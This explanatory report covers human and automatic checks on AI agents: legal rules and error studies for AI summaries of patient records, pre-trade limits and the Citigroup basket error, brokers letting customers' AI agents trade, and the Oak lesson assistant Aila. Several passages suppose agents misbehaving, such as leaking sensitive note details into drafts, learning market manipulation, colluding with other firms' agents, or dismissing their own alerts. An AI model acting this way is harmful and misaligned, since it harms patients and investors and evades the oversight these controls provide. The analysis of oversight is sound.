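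On the same day, Newsom signed AB 1979. It bars health facilities, clinics and physicians' offices from using AI to independently perform any clinical function that the law reserves for licensed professionals, according to the text in GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026). The law exempts documentation and communication that involve no professional judgement, such as reminders.

AB 1979 covers far more of medicine than SB 903 would have, but it is harder to turn into permissions because a clinic has to work out from other laws which functions need a licence. The exemption may not cover even the summarising agent, since deciding which parts of a long history to leave out arguably takes professional judgement. But if the physician reviews the summary and makes the decisions, the agent is probably not performing a reserved function independently.

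### Harm within the permitted scope

An agent can misuse a tool without breaking any rule about who may use it. The summarising agent is allowed to read the psychiatric note once the physician approves, and it is allowed to save a draft. If it copies a sensitive detail from the note into the draft, both tool calls pass their checks, yet receptionists who can open drafts but not psychiatric notes could read that detail. Similarly, the worksheet agent could include a pupil's name and score in a request to an outside illustration service.

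Preventing this requires rules about where information may go after the agent has read it. Lo and colleagues point out that controlling access does not prove that information stays where it should. They cite CaMeL, a defence that tracks which data contributed to a later action and applies rules on their use. More simply, the hospital could give every draft the same restrictions as the most sensitive note the agent has opened, though that might keep the draft from staff who need it.

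An agent's scope can also expand through a series of reasonable requests. A clinic might let the agent read laboratory results in March, hospital letters in May and insurance documents in July, then give it a tool for messaging patients because staff are busy. Each change is small, and nobody may compare the July agent with the one the committee approved. Progent, another system that Lo and colleagues describe, requires approval before an agent's privileges expand. Old permissions can be dangerous too, much as Knight Capital's unused trading function was when new code reactivated it after nine years. Expiry dates would help with permissions nobody needs any more, as long as staff don't renew them all automatically.

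How people use an agent can change its risk even if its permissions stay the same. According to Nonalgorithmic, former senior FDA official Joshua Sharfstein argues, for example, that an agent adjusting blood pressure medication may carry more risk when it is broadly available than when a physician recommends it to an established patient.

Permissions are least effective against mistakes in what the agent writes. Draft legislation that Utah published in November 2026 would class a tool as "assistive" if it drafts notes or suggests a diagnosis but takes no clinical action without a licensed provider's decision (Nonalgorithmic, *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement*, 2026). The summarising agent would fit that description. Even if it read only the right patient's notes and saved only a draft, it could still leave out a recent change of medication.

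## Clinician sign-off on AI summaries of patient records

The clinician who reads a summary is responsible for noticing if it has left out a medicine. Some summaries need the clinician's signature before they enter the record, but others need no signature, so the clinician's reading is the only check.

### From the record to the signature

Suppose the patient with new breathlessness has asthma. Three weeks ago an eye clinic at another hospital prescribed timolol drops for high pressure in her eyes. Timolol can narrow the airways of people with asthma, so the drops may be causing the breathlessness. The only mention of them is in a letter from the eye clinic. A summary can go through eight steps, and the letter can drop out early:

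1. Retrieval: the software gathers notes from the record. It may miss the letter if the clinic filed it as a scanned image.
2. Selection: it picks out the facts that seem to matter for this visit. Eye drops can look irrelevant to breathing.
3. Drafting: a language model turns those facts into a page of text, and may change or invent a detail.
4. Linking: some products connect each sentence to the note it came from.
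5. Review: the physician reads the draft and compares some or all of it with the record.
6. Editing: the physician corrects the text.
7. Signature: the physician accepts responsibility for it.
8. Entry: the software files the text in the record.

If a summary doesn't mention eye drops, the physician can't tell from it whether the software never retrieved the letter that mentions them or processed the letter and left it out.

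Retrieval can seriously limit AI summaries. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, 2026) tested a summarising tool from Epic at UC San Diego Health. Physicians chose the notes, but the notes and summary together could not exceed 8,192 tokens (the units of text that language models process). One physician complained that this had restricted a summary to two notes. The tool used the March 2023 version of GPT-4. Newer models accept far more text (400,000 tokens for GPT-5.1), though Kahl and colleagues warn that longer inputs can confuse a model.

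### Summaries with and without a signature

A summary meant for a physician to read before a visit may never get past the fifth step, because the physician reads it, sees the patient and closes the page. If the summary left out a recent change in medicines and the physician therefore writes "no recent change in medicines" in the visit note, the error enters the record under the physician's signature, even though nobody signed the summary.

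Checking an AI summary properly means reading the whole record, which takes about as long as working without the summary. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* (Shemtob, Nouri and colleagues, 2025), seven British general practitioners wrote 70 simulated records, each covering ten consultations. Clinicians needed a median of 7 minutes and 8 seconds to read and absorb one record, more than 70% of a standard ten-minute appointment. GPT-4 took 16 seconds to summarise one. Kahl and colleagues advise physicians to use these summaries as a starting point when time is short, not as a replacement for reading the chart. This advice is sensible but hard to follow, because physicians who are short of time are the least likely to open the chart.

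A visit note drafted by an AI scribe is easier to review because the physician was in the room for the conversation it records. A discharge summary, which tells the patient and the family doctor what happened in hospital, is somewhere in between. The team knows the patient, but the doctor who finishes the paperwork may have met her only that morning.

Chelsea and Westminster Hospital in London has used an AI tool for discharge summaries since August 2025, according to Digital Health News' *Doctors raise safety concerns about AI discharge summary tool*. EMJ's *Health + AI Tech Show* reported that the tool was live at a second London trust by April 2026. Meeting minutes in NHS England's *Transformation Check and Challenge Group* (2026) describe how it divides the work. The AI drafts the narrative from the clinical notes, and a clinician reviews, edits and finalises it. Clinicians themselves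 write the explanation of medication changes, what they told the patient, and the advice on when to seek help. This is a good limit on the tool's task, because an omission in those parts could do a lot of damage.

The hospital's team reported time savings of 30–40%, better summaries than under current practice, and no safety problems in its audits after discharge. These are the developers' own results. The British Medical Association and the Royal College of GPs have asked for more evidence of safety before a wider rollout.

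### What the rules ask of the reviewer

Under California's AB 3030, a clinic that uses generative AI to write to patients about their health must include a disclaimer and explain how to reach a person (AGORA, *California Assembly Bill 3030*, 2024). A letter needs the disclaimer at the beginning, an online chat throughout, and a phone message at the start and end. Messages about appointments or bills are exempt. In August, the California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026) listed AB 3030 as existing law.

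AB 3030 lets a clinic leave all this out if a licensed or certified provider has "read and reviewed" the message. The law therefore encourages review but does not require it, and when a clinic uses this exemption, the patient gets no notice that AI wrote the text. The law does not define reviewing, so a quick skim might be enough.

*S.B. No. 1188*, as introduced by Texas state senator Kolkhorst, would have required practitioners who used AI for "diagnostic or other purposes" to check the accuracy of all the resulting information before entering it in the patient's record. The Texas Legislature's enacted *S.B. No. 1188*, in force since September 1, 2025, is less strict. It lets practitioners use AI for diagnostic purposes, including recommendations based on a patient's record, if they review all records created with AI in line with the Texas Medical Board's standards for medical records. It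 omits the explicit accuracy check, the requirement to complete it before entry, and the words "or other purposes". The review duty therefore covers a tool that suggests causes for a patient's breathlessness, but may not cover one that only condenses notes.

Texas practitioners must also tell patients that they used AI for diagnosis, even if they reviewed the output, whereas in California review removes this duty. Penalties can reach $5,000 for each negligent violation and $25,000 for each knowing one. After three violations, regulators can suspend or revoke a licence.

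The most detailed instructions come from England. NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings*, published in March 2026, makes the user of an AI scribe responsible for the accuracy of what goes into the record. The user must check the notes every time, soon enough "for a meaningful review", and correct mistakes before the text enters the record. If the scribe has translated a consultation, someone who understands the language may need to check the translation. The second version of NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* also told organisations to audit notes and plan for automation bias. NHS England issued a third version in July 2026.

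| Rule | Who reviews | What | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 3030 | A licensed or certified provider, if the clinic wants to omit the disclaimer | AI-written messages to patients about their health | In practice before sending, since the disclaimer is part of the message |
| Texas SB 1188 | The practitioner who uses AI for diagnostic purposes | All records created with AI | No stated deadline |
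| NHS England's guidance on scribes | The person who uses the scribe | Every note, summary or letter | Before the text enters the record |

These rules apply least to the summary that a physician reads before a visit. It isn't a message to the patient, so AB 3030 does not apply. In Texas, it is unclear whether a summary that nobody files counts as a "record". NHS England wrote its guidance for tools that listen to consultations, not tools that summarize old notes.

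### How often summaries are wrong

Most of the detailed error studies used 2023 versions of GPT-4, so their error rates do not measure how current models perform. The studies still show which kinds of error occur and how much the rates depend on how researchers count errors.

Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, ran what they believe was the largest manual check of AI-written clinical notes at the time. GPT-4 wrote 450 notes from transcripts of mock consultations, in 18 experiments with different prompts and procedures. Two doctors compared each note with its transcript, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, had GPT-4 summarise real notes from 100 emergency visits in San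 Francisco. Draper, Cox and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care*, played recordings of eight acted consultations to seven commercial scribes.

| Study | What the software summarised | Software | Omissions | Hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asgari and colleagues | Mock consultations, 450 notes | GPT-4, June 2023 version | 3.45% of transcript sentences | 1.47% of note sentences |
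| Williams and colleagues | 100 emergency visits, one note each | GPT-4, June 2023 version | In 47% of summaries | In 42% of summaries |
| Kahl and colleagues | Patients' notes, 147 summaries with comments | GPT-4, March 2023 version | 46 comments | 5 comments |
| Shemtob and colleagues | 70 simulated records | GPT-4, used November 2023 to January 2024 | Fewer than in clinicians' summaries | 1 |
| Draper and colleagues | Eight acted consultations | Seven scribes, August 2024 to January 2025 | 83.8% of errors | 7.8% of errors |

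A hallucination here is a statement with no basis in the source. The rates of 1.47% and 42% are not directly comparable, because the first is a share of sentences and the second is a share of whole summaries. Asgari and colleagues found 191 hallucinated sentences in 450 notes, or about 0.42 per note, which is close to what Williams and colleagues found. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a 2026 checklist for reporting such studies, cites hallucination rates from 1.47% to 61.6%, and the choice of unit probably explains some of that spread. It also cites a review of 30 summarisation studies, only one of which analysed the risks to patients.

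Asgari and colleagues rated an error as major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment when left uncorrected. They rated 44% of hallucinations as major but only 16.7% of omissions. A single hallucination is therefore more likely to lead to harm, as they conclude, but omissions were so much more common that the notes had 286 major omissions and only 84 major hallucinations. The 3.45% omission rate also understates the problem, because the sentences counted include greetings and others that no note should keep.

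Draper and colleagues found the same pattern in commercial products. Doctors rated 18.8% of hallucinations and 5.3% of omissions as highly severe, yet omissions made up 60% of severe errors. Every product made mistakes. Some left out smoking habits or details of medicines, and one summary described a non-smoker as a pipe smoker. The number of errors also depended on the consultation, with a median of zero for a headache with a clear diagnosis and five for a rash that needed more tests. A demonstration with a simple case could therefore lead a hospital to greatly overestimate a product's accuracy.

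Most of the errors that Williams and colleagues found were minor, with an average potential for harm of 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 7. Fifteen hallucinations arose because GPT-4 filled in words that the hospital had blacked out to protect privacy, which would not happen with an ordinary record. The most dangerous error was one of these fifteen, in which GPT-4 attributed a patient's vertigo to a probable stroke when the diagnosis was migraine.

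Kahl and colleagues collected comments from ten physicians in a test system that used recent patients' records. The comment counts are not error rates, because physicians could report only what they noticed. One comment concerned a case of aortic stenosis, a narrowed heart valve, that the cardiologist had assessed as severe but the summary listed as "moderate". Kahl and colleagues' description could also mean that the cardiologist's assessment was moderate and the summary overstated it, and either error could mislead a physician. Severe stenosis can cause breathlessness, so a physician who reads that it is moderate could look for the wrong cause of that symptom.

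Clinicians make mistakes in summaries too. In Shemtob and colleagues' study, three clinicians rated each summary without being told who had written it. On average, they gave clinicians' summaries 7.39 out of 10 and GPT-4's 7.00, and they noted inaccuracies 12 times in the clinicians' summaries and 11 times in GPT-4's. GPT-4 was less likely to omit something important but included much more unnecessary information. The raters guessed the author correctly about 90% of the time, so their opinions of AI may have affected the scores. In a smaller comparison, Asgari and colleagues found that clinicians omitted less than the model. But the tasks were different, because the clinicians in Shemtob and colleagues' study had to fit two years of consultations into about 100 words.

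Small changes to the software can matter as much as the choice of model. When Asgari and colleagues rewrote one prompt, major omissions in 25 notes fell from 24 to 10 and major hallucinations from 4 to 1. When they instead had GPT-4 extract a list of facts before writing, major omissions rose to 47 and major hallucinations to 25. The researchers all worked for Tortus, which sells an AI scribe, so they had an interest in showing that errors can be reduced. The failed experiment is perhaps more useful to a hospital, because it shows that an update meant to improve summaries can make them much worse. That is a good reason to test each new version before clinicians rely on it.

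### Why omissions are harder to catch

If a summary wrongly states that the patient has had a stroke, the physician can search the record for "stroke" or ask the patient, and either takes a few seconds. She has no such sentence to check if the summary leaves out the timolol. To find that omission, she has to read the source with the visit in mind and notice that the eye clinic's letter matters. Kahl and colleagues make the same point about missing information in general, as does *For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on scribes.

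O'Kane and colleagues report that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. This is good evidence that review can work, but checking a transcript is easier than checking a summary. A wrong word in a transcript often looks odd, and the person who dictated the note knows what the word should have been. A physician reading a summary of other people's notes usually can't check it from memory.

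A summary's length doesn't help the reviewer much either. Draper and colleagues found that each scribe produced notes of similar length whether the consultation took five minutes or eleven. Longer notes did not have significantly fewer errors.

The physician can at least check where gaps are most dangerous. Draper and colleagues recommend checking medicines and psychosocial details, such as circumstances at home. For the breathless patient, the physician would open the medication list and any letters from the past few months. The timolol would be on the list if someone had added it, but a prescription from another hospital may appear only in a letter.

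In simulations that O'Kane and colleagues cite, a scribe took about one minute to draft a note for a 15-minute consultation, and clinicians spent an average of 4.5 minutes editing each draft. A clinic that books appointments as if the draft were the finished note leaves no time for the review that NHS England expects.

### Links, visible gaps and automatic checks

Links from each sentence in the summary to its source make some errors much quicker to find. If the physician clicks on "moderate aortic stenosis" and the cardiology note opens at the word "severe", she can correct the summary at once. But links do little to reveal omissions.

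Software can also help reviewers find omissions by checking the source documents against the summary. Asgari and colleagues built a screen that took a passage from the note and highlighted the closest match in the transcript, so that reviewers could check for hallucinations. It also matched transcript passages to the note so that they could check for omissions. In a clinic, a similar screen could list the letters that contributed nothing to the summary, including the eye clinic's, but in a record with hundreds of documents, most of that list would be irrelevant. Asgari and colleagues did not test whether the highlighting helped reviewers catch more errors, and none of the five error studies measured the effect of sentence-level links.

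Fixed headings are a simpler aid. The better prompt in Asgari and colleagues' comparison required GPT-4 to mark a problem's status as "unknown" if the transcript did not give it, and always to record whether the patient had drug allergies. If a summary had a heading for medicines started in the past three months, the model would have to write something under it. "None found" might still be wrong, but the physician could check it by asking the patient about tablets, inhalers and drops.

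*MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* describes an automatic check in which a "jury" of language models scores whether facts are present in a clinical summary. It reports that the jury reliably matched physicians' judgement, which would make it practical to monitor far more summaries than physicians could read. It also reports that, with every model tested, drafting in several steps produced more factual summaries than a single prompt but cost more. Asgari and colleagues' failed experiment shows that extra steps do not always help, so a hospital would need results for the particular product it uses.

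A jury whose ratings match those of experts could be very useful for comparing products or spotting a bad update. That agreement doesn't show whether a physician who sees the jury's warnings during a busy clinic will make better corrections. The jury also needs a list of the facts that belong in the summary. If another model writes that list and also classes eye drops as irrelevant to breathing, the check will pass a summary that omits them.

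A member from the Office of the National Data Guardian, which advises on the use of patients' data, worried that clinicians would scrutinise drafts less as they got used to the discharge tool. NHS England's team accepted that this was a known risk. It plans to audit samples over time and to add controls if review times or editing patterns suggest unsafe use. If a doctor signs a three-page draft after eight seconds, the software could reasonably prompt a second look. A long review time is weaker evidence of how carefully the doctor read the draft, because the doctor may have left the page open while answering the phone.

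Audits can find omissions that the signing clinician missed, since an auditor has time to read the source. With AI scribes, however, the source may no longer exist. NHS England's March guidance lets an organisation delete the recording and transcript once a professional has signed off the summary as accurate and adequate, unless the organisation needs them to monitor the tool. Deletion protects patients' privacy, but it may also remove the only evidence that a patient mentioned a symptom the scribe left out. A hospital that wants to know how much its scribe omits therefore has to keep at least a sample of recordings after the notes are signed.

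## Automatic limits on orders before they reach the market

A physician can spend a few minutes checking a summary, but a trader who had to approve each of the share-selling agent's small orders would delay the sale or, more likely, stop reading the orders. People at trading firms therefore set limits beforehand on the size and frequency of orders and on how far their prices may be from the market price. Pre-trade controls then apply these limits to every order.

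### From a proposed order to the exchange

Suppose the agent proposes to sell 500 shares at $20.10 when the last trade was at $20.15. The firm's software could run these checks. RTS 6, the EU regulation on algorithmic trading, requires all of them in some form. The figures are illustrative.

1. Permission: block the order if the agent may not trade this share.
2. Price collar: block it if the price is more than 3% away from the last trade.
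3. Maximum order value: block it if it is worth more than $50,000.
4. Maximum order volume: block it if it is for more than 2,000 shares.
5. Message rate: block it if the agent has already sent 20 new orders, changes or cancellations in the past second.
6. Repeated-execution limit: switch the agent off once it has run its selling routine 200 times, until a designated member of staff switches it back on.
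7. Credit or capital threshold: add the order to everything the agent has already sent, and block it if the total exceeds $1.1 million.

The software sends the order if it passes every check and stops it with a hard block if it fails one. The firm can also set lower thresholds that trigger a soft alert, which refers the order to a trader who can let it through.

The order for 500 shares is worth $10,050 and passes. Value and volume limits catch different errors. If an agent offers 200,000 shares of a ten-cent stock instead of 2,000, the order is worth $20,000 and passes the value limit, but the volume limit stops it.

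The European Commission's RTS 6 requires firms to count each order against the limits as soon as they send it. If the software counted only completed trades, a runaway agent could send hundreds more orders before the exchange reported the first trades.

### A limit on the total

Suppose a firm allows its agent €2 million per order and €10 million in total. The agent gets stuck in a loop and tries to send 500 orders of €50,000 each, or €25 million altogether. Each order is below €2 million, so the per-order limit stops none of them. The running total reaches €10 million with the 200th order, and the software blocks the other 300.

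According to ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), supervisors expect firms to check each small "child" order, the large "parent" order it comes from, and the cumulative total of the child orders. The parent and cumulative checks are partly meant to catch loops like the one at Knight Capital.

The firm also has to decide what to count in the total. A faulty agent might buy €50,000 of shares, sell them and repeat this all day, losing a little each time. A cap on its holdings would not stop it, because the holdings keep returning to zero. A €10 million cap on the combined value of its purchases and sales would stop it after 100 rounds.

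### Who controls the limits

The American market access rule, Rule 15c3-5 (Code of Federal Regulations, 2011), requires a broker to set credit or capital thresholds in advance, both for each customer and for itself, and to reject orders that would exceed them. The broker must also reject orders whose price or size is out of bounds, orders that look like duplicates, and orders for securities the customer may not trade. The rule contains no figures and requires controls "reasonably designed" to manage the risks, so each broker chooses its own thresholds.

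These controls must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", which prevents a customer from raising its own limits. The broker can assign some regulatory checks by contract to a customer that is itself a registered broker and knows the person behind the orders better. It can't assign the credit, price and size limits, and it remains responsible for everything it assigns. According to the National Law Review's account of answers from SEC staff, a broker may use another company's risk software if it keeps exclusive control and doesn't rely solely on that company's assurances. So the developer of a trading agent could supply the checking software, but the broker would have to control the limits.

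| | Rule 15c3-5 in the United States | RTS 6 in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Single orders | Price or size limits, and rejection of apparent duplicates | Price, value and volume limits |
| Accumulated orders | Credit or capital thresholds | Message, repeated-execution, market-risk and credit-risk limits |
| Overriding a block | No procedure in the rule | For a specific trade, in exceptional circumstances |
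| Monitoring | Surveillance staff receive immediate reports of completed trades | Traders and independent risk staff watch in real time |
| Emergency stop | Not mentioned in the rule | Kill switch for any or all open orders |
| Annual check | Review of the controls, and certification by the chief executive | Self-assessment approved by senior management |

ESMA expects trading, risk management and compliance staff to set the limits together, with help from the IT department. Traders know what the business needs, but they also have the strongest reason to want loose limits.

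### Overriding a block

ESMA treats hard blocks as mandatory and strongly recommends soft alerts. It does not count a block as hard if a trader or trading desk can override it. A trader may not override a hard block without a thorough review of the limit behind it, even with someone else's consent, and may not split a blocked order into smaller pieces to get under the limit.

If the firm still wants to send a blocked order, RTS 6 allows a temporary exception for that trade in exceptional circumstances. The risk managers must verify the exception and a designated person must authorise it. This requires approval of each action, but only for the few orders the software has stopped, so the reviewers should have time to check them properly.

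Traders may override soft alerts. ESMA recommends that overriding one require some effort, such as re-entering the order's details, and that repeated alerts also go to the staff who monitor trading.

Blocking an order can also cause losses. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024), on the London broker Citigroup Global Markets, describes a case from May 2018. A client wanted to move 3,516,027 shares from another bank, which required Citigroup to buy and sell that number of shares at the closing price. The exchange rejected both orders because each exceeded its €20 million limit. Citigroup's staff noticed only the rejected purchase and did not resubmit the sale. They split the purchase in two and bought 2 million shares with no price limit before the closing auction ended. This pushed up the closing price, which fell back the next morning, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million.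 Software that blocks half of a paired trade needs to flag or stop the other half.

### Monitoring and the kill switch

Under RTS 6, the trader in charge of an algorithm and an independent risk function must both monitor it while it trades. Their systems must raise an alert within five seconds of a relevant event. An agent sending 20 messages a second could send 100 more in that time, so monitoring can't replace the checks on each order.

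A kill switch must let the firm immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders at every venue. To do this, the firm has to know which algorithm, trader or client sent each order. Otherwise it might have to cancel everyone's orders to stop one agent.

The kill switch doesn't undo completed trades. If an agent was buying one share and selling another to offset the risk, stopping it halfway may leave the firm with an unwanted position. RTS 6 therefore also requires plans for managing leftover positions and a way to shut algorithms down without disrupting the market.

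### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

On May 2, 2022, a trader at Citigroup Global Markets wanted to sell a $58 million basket of European shares but typed 58 million into the field for the number of index units instead of the field for the dollar value. Each unit was worth more than $7,600, so the order system created a basket of $444 billion. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), the trader did not notice because a data feed was down and the system used −1 in place of the missing price. The field the trader checked therefore showed −58,000,000, which looked right, although other fields showed the true total.

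A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, but only 18 were visible without scrolling. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises large banks and investment firms, 65 of the warnings concerned hard blocks and the rest were soft alerts. The trader dismissed all the soft alerts together without reading the whole list. One of them was meant to warn about baskets over $100 million, but because of the missing data it showed only that the system could not find the total. A final confirmation box did show the remaining value, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

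| Stage | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket the trader entered | 349 | $444 billion |
| Stopped by hard blocks | 58 | $248 billion |
| Sent on after the trader's confirmation | 291 | $196 billion |
| Rejected because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
| Accepted by the trading algorithm | 284 | $189 billion |
| Suspended by other controls during trading | 242 | $163 billion |
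| Sold before the trader cancelled the rest | Parts of 283 | $1.4 billion |

The hard blocks stopped more than half the value, but they applied to each stock in the basket separately. The value limit was $2 billion per stock, about 34 times the entire basket that the trader had intended to sell. The average order in the mistaken basket was about $1.3 billion, which was under that limit. As with the 500 orders of €50,000, the missing control was a limit on the total. The London desk had only the soft alert, although Citigroup's New York desk had had a limit on the total since 2013. That limit was $4 billion by the time of the error and would have cancelled the whole basket.

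Human monitoring failed as well. The team that normally watched these orders was on leave, and the desk covering for it did not escalate 284 alerts about unusually large orders. Another team's system filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts. That team e-mailed about the problem 20 minutes after the trader had found the mistake and cancelled the orders. In the 14 minutes the sale lasted, Citigroup sold less than 1% of what the algorithm had accepted, largely because the algorithm was spreading the orders over the day and other controls kept suspending them.

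An index of European shares fell just over 4% within five minutes of the sale starting, and Citigroup lost $48 million. The FCA fined it £27,766,200 and the Prudential Regulation Authority £33,880,000, both after a 30% discount for settling.

No AI agent was involved, and the trading algorithm worked as Citigroup expected. But an agent that confused units with dollars would send the same order, and it could confirm its mistake even faster than the trader did. The case is strong evidence against relying on soft alerts that someone can dismiss all at once, and evidence that hard blocks need to cover the total. But one failure isn't enough to tell how often such blocks succeed.

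### Setting the limits at the right level

A limit must be tight enough to stop bad orders without blocking so many good ones that staff look for ways around it. Citigroup used to suspend trading in a share when its price moved by 5%, but raised that threshold to 15% during the market turmoil of March 2020. Nobody reviewed the new threshold until after the error in 2022, when Citigroup returned it to 5% and cut the limit per share in a basket from $2 billion to $250 million. In another of its systems, traders had changed a maximum-value control 985 times in about a year without the approval that Citigroup's policy required.

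ESMA's advice on calibration came out of an inspection exercise in 2024, which followed the flash crash in Nordic markets that coincided with Citigroup's error. Most firms had pre-trade controls, but their practices differed and were not always robust. The briefing now expects firms to document how they calculate each limit, using quantitative data, and to take at least these factors into account:

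- the kind of trading, since an algorithm that constantly quotes prices differs from one that sells a client's block of shares;
- the full range of signals that could prompt the algorithm to trade;
- the types of securities and the venues;
- the firm's tolerance for risk;
- current prices, volatility and how easily the market can absorb orders.

Firms should test the controls before using them, after major changes to an algorithm that contains them, and after any event suggesting that they don't work. They should also count how often each control is triggered. If no order has ever reached a limit, the limit may be far too high, as Citigroup's was, or the agent may be behaving well. Testing the limit with deliberately bad orders would help show which is true. Those tests should run through the whole chain of systems, because testing systems one at a time, as Citigroup did, can miss gaps between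 them.

ESMA describes firms that use neural networks or generative AI to decide what to trade and a conventional algorithm to turn those decisions into orders, often with no human intervention. It expects these firms to consider the risks of the AI's decisions when they design their controls. A language model may react differently to the same news on two occasions, so the largest order it triggers in testing is a poor guide to the largest it might ever trigger. Basing order limits on what the firm can afford to lose would be safer.

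### What size and speed limits cannot judge

An AI agent that chooses its own trades can do harm without coming near a limit. Suppose a retired customer asks an agent to invest €9,000 carefully, and it puts everything into one speculative mining company in 18 orders of €500. The orders pass the automatic checks because they are small, well spaced and close to the market price. The customer needs the money next year, but the checks don't take that into account. A cap on how much of an account can go into one company's shares would help here, but it can't establish whether an investment suits a person.

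Market manipulation can also consist of orders that each look normal. An agent might place large buy orders that it plans to cancel, so that other traders think demand is rising, and then sell at the higher price. An AI agent could conceivably learn to do this because it is profitable, without anyone asking it to. A message limit catches this pattern only if the agent changes its orders often enough. RTS 6 requires separate surveillance software that looks for signs of manipulation across all of a firm's orders, but this review is retrospective. Its alerts may not arrive until the next trading day, when other investors may already have lost money.

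Collusion is even harder to detect. If agents at two firms each learn that both firms earn more when neither undercuts the other, neither firm's pre-trade controls would detect this, because they check only that firm's orders. Agents can also trade in the same direction without colluding. If thousands of customers use the same language model, it might advise many of them to sell the same share after the same news. Limits on each account would not detect the combined effect.

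### Customers' own AI agents at brokers

During 2026, several brokers let customers connect AI systems such as ChatGPT and Claude to their accounts, but gave the agents very different amounts of authority. In May, IG Australia let an AI system view a customer's positions but not trade, according to Finance Magnates' *Interactive Brokers Opens Accounts to Claude*. Finance Magnates' *Claude Powers Nine of Ten Broker AI Agents* reports that Interactive Brokers, a large US broker, connected Claude to its 4.75 million customer accounts on June 1 and required customers to approve every order. eToro instead gave agents a separately funded sub-account, starting at $200. In August, Germany's Scalable Capital began letting customers trade through AI assistants and called itself the first bank in Europe to do so (Fortune, 2026).

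Interactive Brokers soon made approval of each order optional. On October 21 it introduced Autonomous Trading, which lets a connected agent submit orders on its own, following the customer's criteria (Interactive Brokers, 2026). Robinhood, a US broker with 27.4 million funded customers, had allowed this since it opened its accounts to outside agents in May. In September it added in-app agents, which use OpenAI or Anthropic models, according to *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026).

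| Service | Does the customer approve each order? | Limits on the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Interactive Brokers, standard connection | Yes, the customer reviews and submits it | The agent can only prepare orders |
| Interactive Brokers, Autonomous Trading | No | Cash in a separate partition, certain shares and options, no borrowing or short selling |
| Robinhood, outside agent | Not if the customer has told the agent to trade without asking | Money in a dedicated account |
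| Robinhood, agent in the app | Yes, unless the customer changes the default | Money in a dedicated account |

Finder, a comparison site, is the source for what Robinhood's in-app agents do by default. Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* states that an outside agent can trade only in its dedicated account but can read the positions, balances and order history of all the customer's accounts.

To qualify for Autonomous Trading, a customer must answer a 12-question test or approve and submit at least ten of the agent's trades over two weeks, according to Interactive Brokers' *AI-Powered Portfolio Analysis & Trading Tools*. The test doesn't assess the agent's competence, only the customer's knowledge. Approving ten trades gives the customer some experience of the agent, but all ten could be small purchases on calm days. Interactive Brokers also slows the agent's orders, but its description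 of the service gives no maximum value for a single order. The main cap is therefore the cash in the partition, and an agent might be able to spend all of it on one company's shares.

Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* includes a form of soft alert, a tool that simulates an order and returns warnings before the agent places it. If the customer has told the agent to trade without asking, the agent may be the only one to receive those warnings. An alert that the agent can dismiss by itself is weaker than the pop-up at Citigroup, which reached a person.

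American brokers with market access must apply Rule 15c3-5 to orders from customers' agents too. But the rule's financial limits are meant to control the broker's exposure. If an agent loses a customer's entire $5,000 on shares the customer has already paid for, the broker may face no financial risk. Both brokers hold the customer responsible for the agent's trades.

Stopping an agent may also take more than one step. Robinhood (2026) advertises the ability to disable agents instantly. At Interactive Brokers, customers can revoke an agent's access at any time, but this does not automatically cancel pending or partly completed orders. Revoking access therefore does less than the kill switch that RTS 6 requires of trading firms, and a customer in a hurry could easily miss the difference.

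These limits also depend on how the agent reaches the account. Interactive Brokers warns that linking a browser-based agent gives it full control of the account, "without any controls or limits". Such an agent could use the same buttons as the customer, including the one that submits an order.

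## Teacher checks on generated lessons, feedback and marks

Schools leave most of the checking of AI-generated work to teachers, because software can check the price and size of a trading order far more easily than it can judge whether a worksheet will help a particular class. Checking a mark in a national qualification matters much more than checking a worksheet, because a wrong mark can lose a student a college place, while a poor worksheet may waste half a lesson.

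### From a request to the classroom

Oak National Academy, a public body that gives schools in England free lesson materials, launched an AI lesson assistant called Aila in September 2024. The table follows a hypothetical lesson on adding fractions with different denominators, which a teacher of nine-year-olds asks Aila to create. It is based on the descriptions of Aila in Oak's *Aila (Oak's AI Lesson Assistant)* and *Building Effective Safety Guardrails in AI Education Tools* (Clark, Benton and colleagues, 2025).

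| Stage | What Aila does | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Takes the subject, age group and title, and sets up an empty plan | Software looks for attempts to manipulate the model |
| Curriculum source | Finds similar lessons among Oak's 10,000 or so | The teacher can base the new lesson on one of them |
| Draft | Writes the plan section by section, including likely misconceptions, explanations and quizzes | A separate AI model screens each section for unsuitable content |
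| Editing | Revises a section on request, for example to make it harder | The teacher accepts or changes each section |
| Download | Produces editable slides, a worksheet and two quizzes | Oak expects the teacher to review them again |

The second stage matters for accuracy because subject experts designed Oak's existing lessons. Oak says a new lesson is more accurate if the teacher starts from one of them. A teacher whose topic Oak has never covered has to rely more on the language model, which was OpenAI's GPT-4o when Clark and colleagues wrote.

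Teachers cannot check everything about the source material. In *Row over claim Oak used copyrighted content to build AI tool*, Kenney (2026) reported in November on claims that Oak had developed its AI tool using copyrighted materials without permission from the publishers, who had provided them during the pandemic. Oak responds that the Publishers Association has not identified any specific materials.

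### What the automatic checks look for

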